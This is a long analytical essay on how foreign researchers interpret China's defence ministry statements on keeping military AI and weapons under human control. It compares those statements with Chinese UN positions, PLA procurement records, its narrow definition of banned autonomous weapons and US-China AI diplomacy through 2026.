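# How foreign analysts assess the Chinese defence ministry's statements on military AI

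## What the ministry says and what analysts compare it with

China's Ministry of National Defense speaks publicly for the country's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), and handles their contacts with foreign militaries. It says that people must stay in charge of military artificial intelligence (AI) and that weapons must not escape human control. Meanwhile, the PLA is building AI into its weapons and command systems. Researchers at foreign think tanks and universities have compared the ministry's statements with this build-up, and they disagree about how seriously to take the statements.

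The ministry set out its position at some length on 11 March 2026, when a journalist asked its spokesperson, Senior Colonel Jiang Bin, about reports that the US Department of War (the Pentagon) had demanded unrestricted use of American companies' AI. The journalist added that US forces had used AI tools extensively in operations against Venezuela and Iran. The ministry published Jiang's answer in Chinese and English under the title *人工智能军事应用应坚持由人主导、防止失控*, roughly "People must lead the military use of AI and prevent loss of control". He objected to militaries using AI without restriction, to states using it to violate the sovereignty of others, to letting it influence decisions about war too much, and to giving algorithms power over life and death. He argued that all this weakens ethical restraint and accountability and risks "technological runaway", and that the world of *The Terminator*,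 the 1984 American film about machines that hunt people, "could one day come true".

Jiang then said that China wants "human primacy" to hold in all military applications of AI, and people to control all relevant weapon systems. He did not say which weapon systems are relevant, or what controlling one involves. He added that no country should use a lead in AI to pursue "absolute military dominance", and that governments should work out the rules through a process centred on the United Nations.

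The demand about weapons appears only in the English text. In the Chinese, Jiang says that people should lead military uses of AI (由人主导) and goes straight on to the point about dominance. Press reports differ in the same way. China Daily's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026), a report from the state news agency Xinhua, includes the weapons clause in its first sentence and leaves out *The Terminator*. MLex's *China urges human control over military AI, warns of loss of control* (2026), which gives excerpts in Chinese, has only the more general point that military AI should be human-led. The translator may simply have used a stock phrase, or the ministry may have meant the more concrete promise for foreigners. Either way, the English sentence is weak evidence of what the PLA has heard from Beijing.

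### The occasion, and what came before and after

The question to Jiang arose from a contract dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic over how the military could use the company's models. During the dispute, on 27 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, hours before the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, as Duffy recounts in *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude model for mass surveillance and autonomous lethal warfare, according to Dawn's *China sounds alarm over US military use of AI*. Separately, on 2 March, China's Foreign Ministry spokeswoman, Mao Ning, objected to reports that the Pentagon wanted AI companies' help with automated reconnaissance of Chinese power facilities and networks, as MLex reported in *China raises 'serious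 concerns' over reported US AI plans targeting critical infrastructure* (2026).

Much of what Jiang said was old. In the Chinese text, he says twice that China has "always" held these principles, and his objection to military dominance, at least, had been made before. In September 2025 Defence Minister Dong Jun attacked "an obsession with absolute superiority" at the Xiangshan Forum, the annual security conference that China hosts in Beijing. Laurie Chen of Reuters heard several veiled swipes at the United States in that speech. In March, Jiang added the link to a particular war and a particular contract dispute, as well as the reference to *The Terminator*. He was still indirect, mentioning America only as the country the film comes from.

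Dong returned to the Xiangshan Forum on 16 September 2026 with a milder message. According to *中国防长出席2026年香山论坛* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, he warned of the militarised misuse of emerging technologies and of risks that spill across borders. He proposed that countries hold security dialogues on AI, outer space and the deep sea to assess risks, share experience and make rules. The passage on AI that Sputnik reports contains no demand for human control of weapons. The offer of dialogue is new compared with March, but it is vague, since Dong named no partner, forum or date. The ministry's own summary of the speech, which Science and Technology Daily reprinted as *第十三届北京香山论坛开幕* (2026), is even less specific, mentioning governance of "emerging fields" but not AI.

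AsiaOne's *China defence minister urges nations to curb regressive historical trends* (2026) says Dong's speech had few specifics, did not directly criticise Washington and stayed close to long-held Chinese positions. He gave it a week before Xi Jinping's expected visit to the United States for a summit with Donald Trump.

News outlets took the March statement as a message to Washington from the start, as in TRT World's headline, *China warns US military use of AI could breach ethical limits*. Analysts have written much less about the statement, but Morris, Gao and Cheng (2026) address it directly in *PLA Watch #18*, a bulletin of the Asia Society's Center for China Analysis. They call Beijing's criticism of American battlefield AI "ultimately hypocritical", because the PLA is developing the same kinds of capability and will almost certainly use them. They do not say that Washington was the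 chief target. *Chinese narratives around Anthropic highlight contradictions for the US*, from the Atlantic Council, another American think tank, examines Chinese commentary on the Anthropic dispute but not Jiang's answer. It concludes that Beijing gains from heightening the sense of risk around US military AI, and that the Chinese political apparatus was framing the episode partly for readers at home.

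The evidence that Washington was the main target is circumstantial but fairly good. The question concerned only American conduct, the answer came within two weeks of the first bombs on Iran, and the criticism disappeared when a summit was near. Jiang's words may still describe what China believes, since a government can time a criticism to embarrass a rival and also mean it. Morris and colleagues' own survey also complicates the charge of hypocrisy, because the PLA articles they reviewed call for more autonomy in weapons and faster decisions but consistently insist on human control.

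### Who speaks and who commands

The PLA belongs to the Communist Party, not the Chinese state. It takes orders from the Central Military Commission, a party body that Xi Jinping chairs. The Ministry of National Defense is outside that chain of command and does not direct the forces it speaks for. Its spokespeople brief the press, and its minister meets foreign counterparts. At the 2026 forum, Dong held talks with ministers from Myanmar, Belarus and several other countries. The Foreign Ministry handles negotiations. It represents China in UN discussions of autonomous weapons, and it sent Li Chijiang, a senior official in its arms control department, to lead the Chinese delegation at an international summit on military AI.

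It is therefore hard to know who is bound by Jiang's statement of China's position on human control. He was speaking to journalists, and he cited no rule from the Commission, which would have to issue any such rule for commanders. The same uncertainty applies to the diplomats, who can endorse a principle abroad but cannot write it into PLA regulations.

However, the different bodies use very similar language. At the summit Li called on countries to give up the obsession with "absolute military advantage" and to ensure that relevant weapon systems "always remain under human control", according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*. This is almost word for word the English version of Jiang's answer. On the eve of Dong's 2026 speech, the Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun answered a question about AI in general, not about weapons, by calling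 for safeguards to keep AI from "getting out of control", according to Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026). Such similar wording suggests that somebody above the ministries has approved a common line.

The Commission's own newspaper, *PLA Daily*, takes a similar position. Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, finds that the newspaper's articles have for years repeated the reassurance that machines may sort data and draft options, but final authority and responsibility belong to the human commander. The principle therefore has some standing with the Commission, which gives the orders, but foreign analysts have no published order that explains how a unit should apply it.

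The PLA's term for its military AI build-up is intelligentization (智能化), which means building AI and related technologies into its forces and operations. Frank O'Donnell of the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network described it to Euronews (2026) as a "systemic effort" that reaches from robots and unmanned vehicles to the systems officers use to make decisions. China's 2019 defence white paper noted the PLA's growing focus on intelligentization, and the 14th Five-Year Plan called for the military to speed it up together with mechanization (the spread of machines) and informatization (the spread of digital networks). But when *China's Military AI Roadblocks* was published in 2024 by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), the PLA had released no official guidance on how it means to fight an intelligentized war. CSET described the definitions as "purposefully vague".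 Outsiders therefore have to infer from other material how much human commanders will decide in such a war.

### The evidence analysts use

Official statements are the easiest material to collect. They record what China has told the world it accepts, and their dates let analysts see when a phrase appears or disappears. But they are poor evidence of motive. In *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, a discussion published by DigiChina, a Stanford forum on Chinese technology policy, one contributor suggests that Xi's choice of words at the conference could indicate a stronger worry about AI systems behaving unpredictably. The same discussion uses an essay in the party's main theory journal to argue that the party may be moving to a broader idea of human control that includes human judgment and power, but only if the essay is taken "at face value". Close reading seldom supports firmer conclusions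 than these. It also depends on having the right text, as the two versions of Jiang's answer and the two accounts of Dong's speech show.

PLA writings are closer to the people who will use the weapons. Chinese strategists and defence academics have published thousands of commentaries, reports and journal articles, which CSET uses to gauge Chinese thinking when it lacks the guidance itself. Some of the writers work close to the top of the military. For example, Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng, whose article on war and highly capable AI circulates in English as *PLA Daily translation reflections on warfare brought by AGI*, both work at the National Defense University, which answers directly to the Central Military Commission and trains the most senior commanders. Still, these articles present their writers' own arguments rather than PLA decisions, and when a writer repeats the official line, readers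 cannot easily tell whether the writer believes it or feels obliged to say it.

The day before Dong's 2026 speech, *PLA Daily* printed *推动智能向善，共筑安全屏障* (Xie, 2026), which warns that biased data could magnify strategic misjudgment and that out-of-control autonomous systems could escalate a conflict. Xie works at the Academy of Military Sciences, a PLA research body, and may well be worried about both risks. But the article also praises China's record on AI governance and promotes the forum that was about to open, so it would read much the same if it were only an authorised message. Frank admissions of trouble inside the PLA, in journals that few foreigners read, would be stronger evidence of real concern.

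PLA writers can also endorse human control in a quite narrow sense. Several *PLA Daily* articles describe a commander setting the intent and the AI carrying it out, according to a report by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, an American think tank, that Euronews cites. The commander is in charge in that sense, but may not approve each strike.

Purchasing records are useful because they are not written to impress foreign diplomats. CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List*, from February 2026, draws on thousands of requests for proposal, in which military units describe what they want to buy and invite bids. A companion CSET study uses 2,857 notices of AI-related contract awards. Both cover 2023 and 2024. These records show what units wanted and what suppliers agreed to provide, but not whether the products work or whether troops have them. They also need not reveal what rules the users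 will follow, and the most secret programmes presumably leave no public notice. Product labels do not fill these gaps. Kania (2020), in *"AI Weapons" in Chinese Military Innovation*, a Brookings study, found it difficult to judge from outside how sophisticated Chinese weapons labelled "autonomous" or "intelligentized" really are.

China's conduct in talks is another test of the statements, because a commitment constrains a government far more than a press answer does. At the summit where Li spoke up for human control, China declined to join the declaration on responsible military AI, as did the United States. A refusal does not by itself show whether a government rejects the principle, dislikes particular wording, distrusts the sponsors or will not bind itself while its rival stays free. CSET's February 2026 study predicts no binding commitments between Washington and Beijing, but still recommends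 talks on decision-support systems, the software that gathers data and proposes options or targets to a commander. It suggests that continued discussion could produce minimum technical standards and reduce the chance of miscalculation.

Analysts interpret this evidence in three main ways, and several hold more than one of these views. Some think China keeps its wording vague on purpose to earn credit for restraint without giving up any options, a practice they call strategic ambiguity. Some think what the PLA buys and what Chinese negotiators refuse contradict what the ministry says. Others think the statements reflect real worries inside the PLA about unreliable AI.

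## The view that China's wording is deliberately ambiguous

On 13 April 2018, Chinese diplomats at UN talks in Geneva announced a "desire to negotiate and conclude" a ban on the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons. The same day, the Chinese air force released details of a contest to test fully autonomous drone swarms. Kania (2018) compared the two announcements in *China’s Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* and argued that the diplomats' commitment was unlikely to stop Beijing from building such weapons. Kania was then at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank.

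Strictly speaking, the announcements do not conflict, because the delegation stressed that its ban was "limited to use only". A country could accept it and go on developing, testing and storing the weapons. The 1995 Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons, which China had named as a model, set a precedent by forbidding states to use or transfer such lasers but not to develop them. Still, a military that owns a weapon can quickly break a promise not to use it, and other countries have little chance of predicting this.

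Kania's better evidence comes from China's written submissions. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapon through separate protocols. In December 2016 China told the treaty's members that it supported a legally binding protocol on lethal autonomous weapons (roughly, weapons that select and attack targets without further human action). In its April 2018 paper, China dropped that support and asked only for "full consideration" of how general legal norms apply. A few days later its diplomats called for the ban. Other delegations could therefore quote China on either side of the question.

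Kania connects this with what the PLA calls legal warfare (法律战), the use of law to constrain and discredit an adversary while avoiding constraints oneself. She suggests that Beijing may have wanted to pressure the United States and other democracies, where the public is more sensitive about such weapons. She cites no Chinese document that states this aim.

She argues that China wants to keep the option of using lethal autonomous weapons, which it could do without having decided to use them. She does not predict that the PLA will use them. In 2018 she thought the technology was too brittle, and she noted that a military built on centralised party control hesitates to give even its own people much freedom, let alone machines.

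### What the ban would cover

In the 2018 paper, China also defined lethal autonomous weapons by five characteristics, and much of Kania's case depends on them. China (2022) repeated them with small changes in a working paper for the same talks, this time as characteristics of "unacceptable" autonomous weapons.

For example, a unit might send a drone to circle over an area and destroy air-defence radars. The drone would find and attack each radar without further human approval, but its operator could call it back at any time.

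| Condition | China's wording in 2022 | Does the drone meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Lethality | "sufficient lethal payload (charge) and means" | Yes, it carries a warhead |
| Autonomy | "absence of human intervention and control" throughout the task | Arguable: nobody approves the targets, but the operator can step in |
| Impossibility of termination | "no way to terminate the operation" once it has started | No, the operator can recall it |
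| Indiscriminate killing | kills and maims "regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets" | No, it looks for radars |
| Evolution | learns by itself and expands its capabilities beyond "human expectations" | No, if its software stays the same in flight |

The drone clearly does not meet the condition on termination. It also does not meet the condition on indiscriminate killing if it can tell radars from other things, or the condition on evolution if it does not learn. One unmet condition is enough to keep it outside the ban only if a banned weapon must meet all five. Definitions usually require every condition to be met, but the 2018 list, as Kania quotes it, does not make this explicit. China was more explicit in 2022, when it suggested a prohibition for weapons "with all of the five characteristics", though it wrote only that countries "could consider" working towards that prohibition.

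One phrase in the 2022 paper makes this slightly unclear. China wrote that the characteristics of unacceptable weapons "should include but not limited to" these five. That might leave room for banning other kinds of weapon later, or it might mean that a weapon would have to meet further conditions, which would make the ban even narrower. But the only ban China suggests in the paper is for weapons that meet all five. Gerald Mako of the Cambridge Central Asia Forum, in the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026), also reads the conditions as cumulative, and finds that China kept them unchanged through the 2025 talks.

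The ban would therefore not cover the drone. It would probably belong in China's other class, "acceptable" weapons, which may have "a high degree of autonomy" as long as people can suspend them at any time and they comply with the laws of war. China wants countries to regulate these weapons but choose the specific measures themselves. For this drone, the PLA would need to satisfy only Chinese regulators.

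Some weapons are neither banned nor acceptable under China's definitions. A missile that picks its own target and cannot be stopped after launch, but never learns, lacks at least one of the five characteristics required for a ban. But it doesn't meet China's test for an acceptable weapon, because nobody can suspend it. The same problem arises if an enemy jams the radio link to a drone, because its operator can no longer recall it. China's paper does not settle such cases, which are likely to matter in a war where both sides jam communications.

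Kania returned to the definition in her 2020 Brookings study and called it "perplexing yet revealing". She observed that no military seems to want a weapon that its own operators cannot stop. A weapon that kills indiscriminately would already violate the law of armed conflict, and the enemy could manipulate what a weapon learns on the battlefield. On this account, China proposed to ban weapons that nobody was trying to build, and left out those that most militaries, including the PLA, were developing.

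She also contrasts China's definition with the one in the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, which covers any weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The radar-hunting drone fits that definition. It also fits the one in the PLA's own dictionary, which in 2011 defined an "AI weapon" as one that uses AI to pursue, distinguish and destroy targets automatically. The PLA's broad definition and the narrow one that diplomats gave foreigners have different purposes, so the contrast is less damning than it first looks. The dictionary describes a type of weapon, while the diplomats were proposing what to prohibit. The Pentagon's broad definition does not commit it to banning anything either.

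Chinese delegates have rejected the charge that their definition is narrow. They told interviewers that rapid technological progress could soon produce weapons with no human oversight, especially in advanced countries such as the United States. The interviews appear to come from *Weaponised Artificial Intelligence and Chinese Practices of Human–Machine Interaction* (Qiao-Franco and Bode, 2023), published in *The Chinese Journal of International Politics*.

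The delegates have a point about autonomy, since a ban on weapons with no human control would cover real weapons if militaries are about to remove people from the process. Their answer is less convincing on the other conditions. A military that gave up human oversight to gain speed would still want to be able to stop its weapons and choose what they attack, and either ability would put those weapons outside the Chinese ban.

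### Competing interests inside China

Qiao-Franco and Bode agree with Kania that China supports a ban while promoting a narrow idea of what it should cover, but they explain this differently. They argue that China's official position is ambivalent because it is shaped by competing practices in the economy, science and technology, defence and diplomacy. Through their everyday work, Chinese actors in these fields develop different ideas of how much control people should keep and how much autonomy machines may have.

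The UN papers can be read as compromises between ministries. In a passage of the 2018 paper that Kania quotes, China warned against any prejudged outcome that "may impede the development of AI technology". An official responsible for industry might well have wanted that sentence. In the 2022 paper, China objected that general prohibitions could undermine countries' "legitimate defense capabilities", an objection one would expect from the armed forces. The same paper also discusses humanitarian concerns and the common values of humanity at some length. Each ministry could easily have contributed its own paragraph, though nobody outside the Chinese government has seen the drafts.

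The two explanations are hard to distinguish using the published texts, and both can be true. A government may end up with vague wording because its ministries disagree, then keep it because it proves useful. The five conditions have stayed the same for years, which suggests that Beijing is at least content with them. However, compromises between ministries also tend to last, because nobody wants to reopen the argument.

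If Qiao-Franco and Bode are right, foreign governments have more reason to keep talking to China, because some people who shape its position may want stricter limits. Qiao-Franco is fairly hopeful. In *When AI Pulls the Trigger*, a Radboud University interview about regulating autonomous warfare, she argues that governments plainly do not want to leave life-and-death decisions to machines.

### China's record since late 2025

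Kania wrote before most of the recent diplomacy, in which China has continued to support binding rules in principle while putting them off. In October 2025 it told the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee that it favoured negotiating a binding agreement "when the conditions are mature", according to the Chinese foreign ministry's text. It said countries should first agree on working definitions and on the scope of the rules. On 6 November the committee voted on a resolution calling on countries to finish the groundwork for such an agreement within a year. Mako reports in a Lieber Institute article that 156 states voted for it, the United States and Russia voted against, and China abstained.

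Three weeks later, China's State Council Information Office published a white paper, *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025), with a chapter on governing emerging fields such as outer space, cyberspace and AI. Tianjiao Jiang, who teaches at Fudan University in Shanghai, notes in *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies* that no earlier Chinese white paper on arms control had given these fields a chapter. Jiang sees this as a sign that Beijing intends to help design the world's security rules and is increasingly worried about how the new technologies interact.

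In the white paper's passage on nuclear weapons, the government argues that transparency about "intentions and policies" has the most practical significance under present conditions. If it thinks about AI in the same way, it may regard a declared principle of human control as sufficient openness and see little need to add the details that foreigners ask for. This could explain the vague wording without any intent to deceive, although the vagueness would also be very convenient for the PLA.

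Also on 27 November, the UN issued a working paper in which China (2025) told the treaty's members that it wanted the expert talks to make "substantive progress as soon as possible". In the paper, China repeats the usual principles and describes the convention as the best forum, but it neither includes the five conditions nor calls for a ban.

In February 2026, 85 countries attended the summit in A Coruña, Spain, where Li Chijiang spoke in favour of human control. Only 35 signed the declaration, and China and the United States declined to. Capacity's *US and China snub military AI agreement at global summit* (2026) describes the text as 20 non-binding points, including human oversight of AI-enabled weapons, training for the people who use them, and clear chains of command. China's own 2022 paper calls for such training. China therefore refused a non-binding text whose best-known principle,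 human oversight, it already endorsed.

The reporter Jin Liang gave a Chinese explanation in *Beijing Daily*, a Communist Party newspaper. According to Geopolitechs' summary, he wrote that China doubted the vague wording of principles such as "responsible use" and thought the declaration did nothing to offset the advantages of countries that already lead in the technology. He added that China is catching up quickly and needs to preserve "strategic space" to develop and deploy military AI. Jin accused the United States of avoiding obligations in order to retain "strategic ambiguity" over autonomous weapons, which is what Kania suspects of China. Jin is a journalist and his article does not commit the government, but he is unusually frank about China's wish to keep its options open.

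The treaty's members met again in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026 to decide whether to negotiate rules on autonomous weapons. They agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling whether it would be binding. A group of government experts will report back in 2028. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the two countries weakened the drafts over the last two days, with Russia refusing even the word "negotiate". He does not mention China. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, reports that two EU diplomats listed other countries that resisted binding rules, including Britain, Japan, South Korea, Turkey and Israel, but not China.

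Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), a summary of coverage in *The Guardian*, is the one report of what China wanted. It lists China among the states that expressed support or willingness for a new protocol. The summary is second-hand and imprecise. It puts European and NATO states in the same group, but then names Britain, France and Germany among those that resisted a binding law. China may have supported a treaty, or only some kind of document. It also risked little by expressing support, because the convention works by consensus and Russia was certain to object. Even so, China could have joined the objectors, and no available account lists it among them.

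### Ambiguity or ordinary caution

Other major powers also avoid binding limits. Kania acknowledges that the United States, Russia, Israel, France and Britain had all rejected proposals for a ban by April 2018, and Mako finds that other major powers also reveal little about the autonomous weapons they are building. BTW Media reported that at A Coruña the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described a "prisoner's dilemma" in which countries favour responsible AI in theory but fear a disadvantage if their adversaries ignore the rules. That fear would be enough to explain why China hesitates to sign agreements.

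The strongest point in favour of Kania's reading is that caution alone does not explain why China called for a ban. Jinghan Zeng, a professor who gave evidence to a UK Parliament committee, said that China's repeated calls for one set it apart from the other major players. A merely cautious government could have openly refused to support a ban, as Washington did. China instead took credit for supporting one, then defined the banned weapons so narrowly that the PLA would have to give up almost nothing.

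However, the five conditions have been fairly clear since 2022, though they are narrow. Any diplomat who reads the paper can see that China means to keep weapons with a high degree of autonomy, and a government trying to hide this would probably not have written it down. "Ambiguous" better describes China's wording on human control and on a treaty. China has not explained what human control requires of a commander, and the ministry left the same gap in its March 2026 statement when it referred to "relevant" weapon systems. Nor has China specified what would make conditions "mature" enough for a treaty, so it can always say that they are not.

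Caution could also explain some of this. *International Regulation of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Liu 2025) reports that countries in general still disagree about how to define these weapons and how to ensure human control over them. Jiang thinks researchers need to study actual military uses of AI before anyone can define meaningful human control in practice. China was already insisting that definitions come first in *The position paper submitted by the Chinese delegation*, from December 2016, when it still supported a binding protocol in writing. The demand is older than the narrow definition, so Beijing did not invent it to protect that definition.

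A government that is vague out of caution should become more specific as the technology and the talks develop, whereas one that values vagueness for its own sake should stay vague even when answering would do it little harm. China became more specific between 2018 and 2022, when it stated that the ban was for weapons with all five characteristics and described what it would accept. It has added little since, and at A Coruña it turned down even a non-binding text. There is therefore good evidence that China wants to keep its freedom of action, but weaker evidence, mostly from the last few years, that it chose vague words for that purpose.

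The expert group will give other countries a chance to press China before 2028. They could ask whether it would permit a missile that nobody can stop once it is launched but that does not learn, or whether a drone remains under human control when its radio link fails. China could answer without revealing any secret programme. If its diplomats kept declining to answer while other powers stated their positions, ordinary caution would become a much less plausible explanation for China's ambiguous wording.

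## The view that China's conduct contradicts its statements

Other analysts focus less on what China's statements mean than on what the country does. Morris and colleagues called Beijing's criticism of American battlefield AI hypocritical because the PLA is developing the same capabilities. Gregory Allen, a former Pentagon official, revealed that the PLA had privately refused the kind of talks on military AI that China was publicly calling for. The first criticism concerns China's promise to keep people in control of weapons and the second mostly concerns its offers of dialogue, so China could keep one commitment and break the other.

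The promise about weapons has become firmer since March. On 24 September 2026, a journalist asked Jiang Bin about American media reports that US forces use AI widely in their operations. According to Sina Finance's *国防部：人工智能军事应用应当坚持以人主导* (2026), Jiang answered that people should lead military uses of AI and that weapon systems must always remain under human control (确保武器系统始终处于人类控制下). In March, the demand for human control appeared only in the English version of his answer and covered only "relevant" weapon systems. He made the September demand in Chinese and, at least in Sina's short report, dropped the qualifier. This makes it a better standard for judging the PLA's conduct, although Jiang still did not define control.

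### What the PLA asks companies to build

CSET assembled more than 9,000 unclassified, AI-related requests for proposal that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. Its researchers used keyword searches and language models to find them among a larger set of purchasing documents. A language model translated each request into English, and the researchers then read a large subset, consulting the original Chinese. A 2021 CSET study covered 343 contracts rather than requests, so comparing the two totals would not measure how fast the PLA's demand has grown.

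Many of the requests were for decision-support systems. Some units wanted software that would collect news, social media posts and business data to predict social unrest and political tensions. At least one wanted to help commanders plan responses to major events in China or abroad. Other requests were for battlefield use, such as a "collaborative tactical cloud" to connect reconnaissance with supporting fire. CSET concludes that the PLA wants to combine more data, decide faster and strike more precisely, partly to make up for what it sees as weaknesses in its officers.

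These requests appear to conflict with Jiang's statement in March, when he objected to letting AI influence decisions about war too much. PLA units had been requesting software meant to influence such decisions for at least two years. He could reply that some advice from a machine is acceptable, and he never explained how much would be too much. Other countries also use decision-support software, and CSET mentions the American Maven Smart System, Israel's Lavender and Gospel, and Ukraine's Delta. An officer can make the final decision with any such system, so buying one does not violate the principle of human control.

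The requests about targeting are closer to the use of force. American doctrine divides targeting into six steps: finding a target, fixing it (locating and identifying it), tracking it, choosing a weapon and a time, engaging it, and assessing the damage. Most of the targeting requests that CSET found deal with finding, fixing and tracking, and a few with assessing damage. For example, units asked for software to recognise submarines from sonar data or pick out camouflaged soldiers. An officer could still decide whether to fire at what the software finds.

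CSET also found units requesting technology to help missiles tell targets from background clutter, and AI to improve how torpedoes home in on targets. A missile that can do this partly selects its own target after launch. But militaries have used homing torpedoes since the Second World War, and they generally regard launching one as the human decision that matters.

CSET contrasts China's stated opposition to putting weapons in outer space with its demonstrated ability to destroy satellites in orbit. CSET also found several requests for algorithms to calculate a satellite's orbit, which would allow more precise tracking and perhaps targeting. However, its researchers had trouble telling whether "algorithm" meant AI or ordinary orbital mechanics, and the Chinese word for "target" (目标) can also mean an object that is merely being observed.

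The requests have larger limits as evidence. CSET found none for major weapons systems, and most of those it reviewed had fairly small budgets and short timelines, often three to six months. CSET takes this as a sign that the PLA is experimenting and building prototypes. A unit making such a request is probably testing an idea that it may well abandon.

CSET also largely left out requests for robotics and autonomous vehicles, which it plans to analyse separately. Those requests are the most likely to show whether the PLA wants weapons that choose their own targets, so the study can't settle that question.

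Outsiders cannot easily check the study. The requests are no longer online, and CSET does not cite individual documents because they are sensitive, although it invites readers to ask about its sources. Until other researchers obtain the documents, they must rely on CSET's translations and its choice of what to quote.

### Does the request for 80 aircraft break the promise?

In one request in the collection, a unit wanted a system that could control more than 80 "airborne assets" at once, at distances of more than 200 miles, which sounds hard to reconcile with human control. CSET notes that such command systems can coordinate surveillance and missile attacks and pass information quickly from sensors to weapons. CSET does not say whether these aircraft would be armed or how many people would supervise them.

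If the aircraft only carry cameras, the ministry's promise about weapons does not apply to them. But if they are armed and each finds one possible target in the same ten minutes, a single operator would have seven and a half seconds per target, hardly enough to look at an image, let alone check for civilians. Ten operators would have 75 seconds per target. The same equipment could thus allow real human judgment or reduce it to a formality, depending on staffing and the rules for opening fire, neither of which a request for proposal has to mention.

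The ministry may not mean that a person must approve every strike. An operator who could recall all 80 aircraft at any time would meet the standard in China's 2022 UN paper even if the aircraft chose their own targets, at least while the radio link held.

The request can even count slightly in the PLA's favour, because a military content to let its drones act alone would have less need to control them from 200 miles away. The unit wanted commanders to stay in contact with their aircraft, though perhaps only for efficiency.

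The request therefore does not break China's promise as worded. If the aircraft were armed and had too few operators to consider each target, the request would break a stricter promise that a person will approve each use of force, but China has not made that promise.

### The talks that the PLA refused

Allen's evidence is more direct. He was director of strategy and policy at the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center before he joined the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. In *One Key Challenge for Diplomacy on AI*, published by CSIS in May 2022, he disclosed that the Pentagon had twice asked the Chinese military for a dialogue on reducing the risks of AI. Both times, the Chinese military refused to allow the topic on the agenda.

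Allen worried more about accidents than deliberate attacks. He imagined that a Chinese early-warning system using AI might wrongly report an American surprise attack, and that China might retaliate. American safeguards could not prevent this, because the fault would lie in Chinese software. Allen therefore wanted the two militaries to discuss such failures directly.

Meanwhile, prominent Chinese figures were calling for this kind of diplomacy. Zhou Bo, a PLA senior colonel, wrote in the *New York Times* in 2020 that the two countries would almost certainly need more rules on AI. Fu Ying, a senior figure in China's legislature, published similar appeals. Allen thought China had little reason to follow them up, because it was already earning praise for proposing talks and the United States was publishing much about its own safeguards without asking for anything in return.

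Allen is the only witness to the refusals, and he gives neither their dates nor the PLA's reasons. But he held a post in which he would have known about them. He also said the facts were unclassified, which would have made it easier for other officials to contradict him. His account is credible, and it is hard to reconcile with China's public enthusiasm for dialogue.

The refusal to hold talks is weaker evidence about human control. A military might refuse such talks to hide how good or bad its AI is, or because it distrusts the country asking. Neither motive would mean that it plans to let machines decide whom to kill. The people calling for talks were also not the people refusing them, and neither an officer's newspaper article nor the Foreign Ministry's speeches commit the PLA. Allen noted this divide himself, and it was one of his reasons for insisting on direct talks between the Pentagon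 and the PLA.

The refusals also left the United States unable to check Chinese practice. The Pentagon publishes its directive on autonomy in weapons, but foreign analysts have no PLA order on human control to read, and this secrecy does not show whether the PLA has careful rules or none. Allen wrote that Washington knew very little about how well the PLA tested its AI, how seriously it took ethics, or what procedures it had for preventing accidents.

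Allen also accused Chinese companies, including some that the military owns and controls, of building and exporting weapons that they openly advertised as capable of lethal autonomy. At the same time, China was telling the UN that it supported a ban on using such weapons. Allen names no company or product in the article. Sellers also have a reason to exaggerate their weapons' autonomy, which Kania found outsiders can hardly check.

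China could answer that its proposed ban applied only to use, and that its narrow definition would probably exclude anything on the market. That is a reasonable defence against the charge that China broke its word, but it does little to answer the charge of insincerity, because the blinding-laser protocol that China had cited as a model bans transfers as well as use. A government that wanted similar rules for autonomous weapons would have good reason to stop its own companies from advertising them to foreign buyers.

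### What China has agreed to since

The record of the last two years is more favourable to China. In November 2024 Xi Jinping and Joe Biden, then the US president, agreed that humans, not AI, would always make the final decision to use nuclear weapons. This commitment came from the commander of the PLA rather than from a diplomat. It is the best piece of evidence against the idea that China will talk about military AI but never agree to anything.

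The commitment was also easy to make, because leaders who control nuclear weapons have little wish to let a machine decide whether to use them. It does not cover the accident Allen described. If a faulty AI system reported an attack and a Chinese leader believed the report and ordered a launch, a human would still have made the final decision.

In CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (May 2026), Jacob Stokes and Daniel Remler proposed that experts work out what the nuclear agreement requires in practice, and that the two governments expand their talks to conventional weapons. They asked, for example, what should happen if an AI system launches a cyberattack against the wrong target, or if one country's autonomous ship collides with another's. Officials who had discussed such cases would find it easier to tell an accident from an attack.

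Stokes and Remler acknowledge that Beijing has a poor record of keeping bilateral commitments, such as a 2015 cybersecurity deal, and that sceptics expect any agreement to constrain the United States more than China. They reply that Washington already has a policy on military AI, so its diplomats can promote responsible behaviour without giving up capabilities. They add that if China withdrew from talks or used them for show, other countries would see which side was being difficult. This is a good argument for holding talks, but it does not depend on China keeping its promises.

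The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University in Beijing have also argued for engagement through their unofficial dialogue. Participants can explore definitions and awkward scenarios without committing their governments, so a Chinese scholar's agreement there is weak evidence of what the PLA will do.

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI, and official talks resumed in September 2026. A spokesperson for China's Commerce Ministry said the two countries had held the first AI dialogue under their trade consultations, at a round in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, during Xi's state visit to Washington, he and Donald Trump agreed to establish a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November. They also agreed on a communication channel for incidents involving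 AI, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026).

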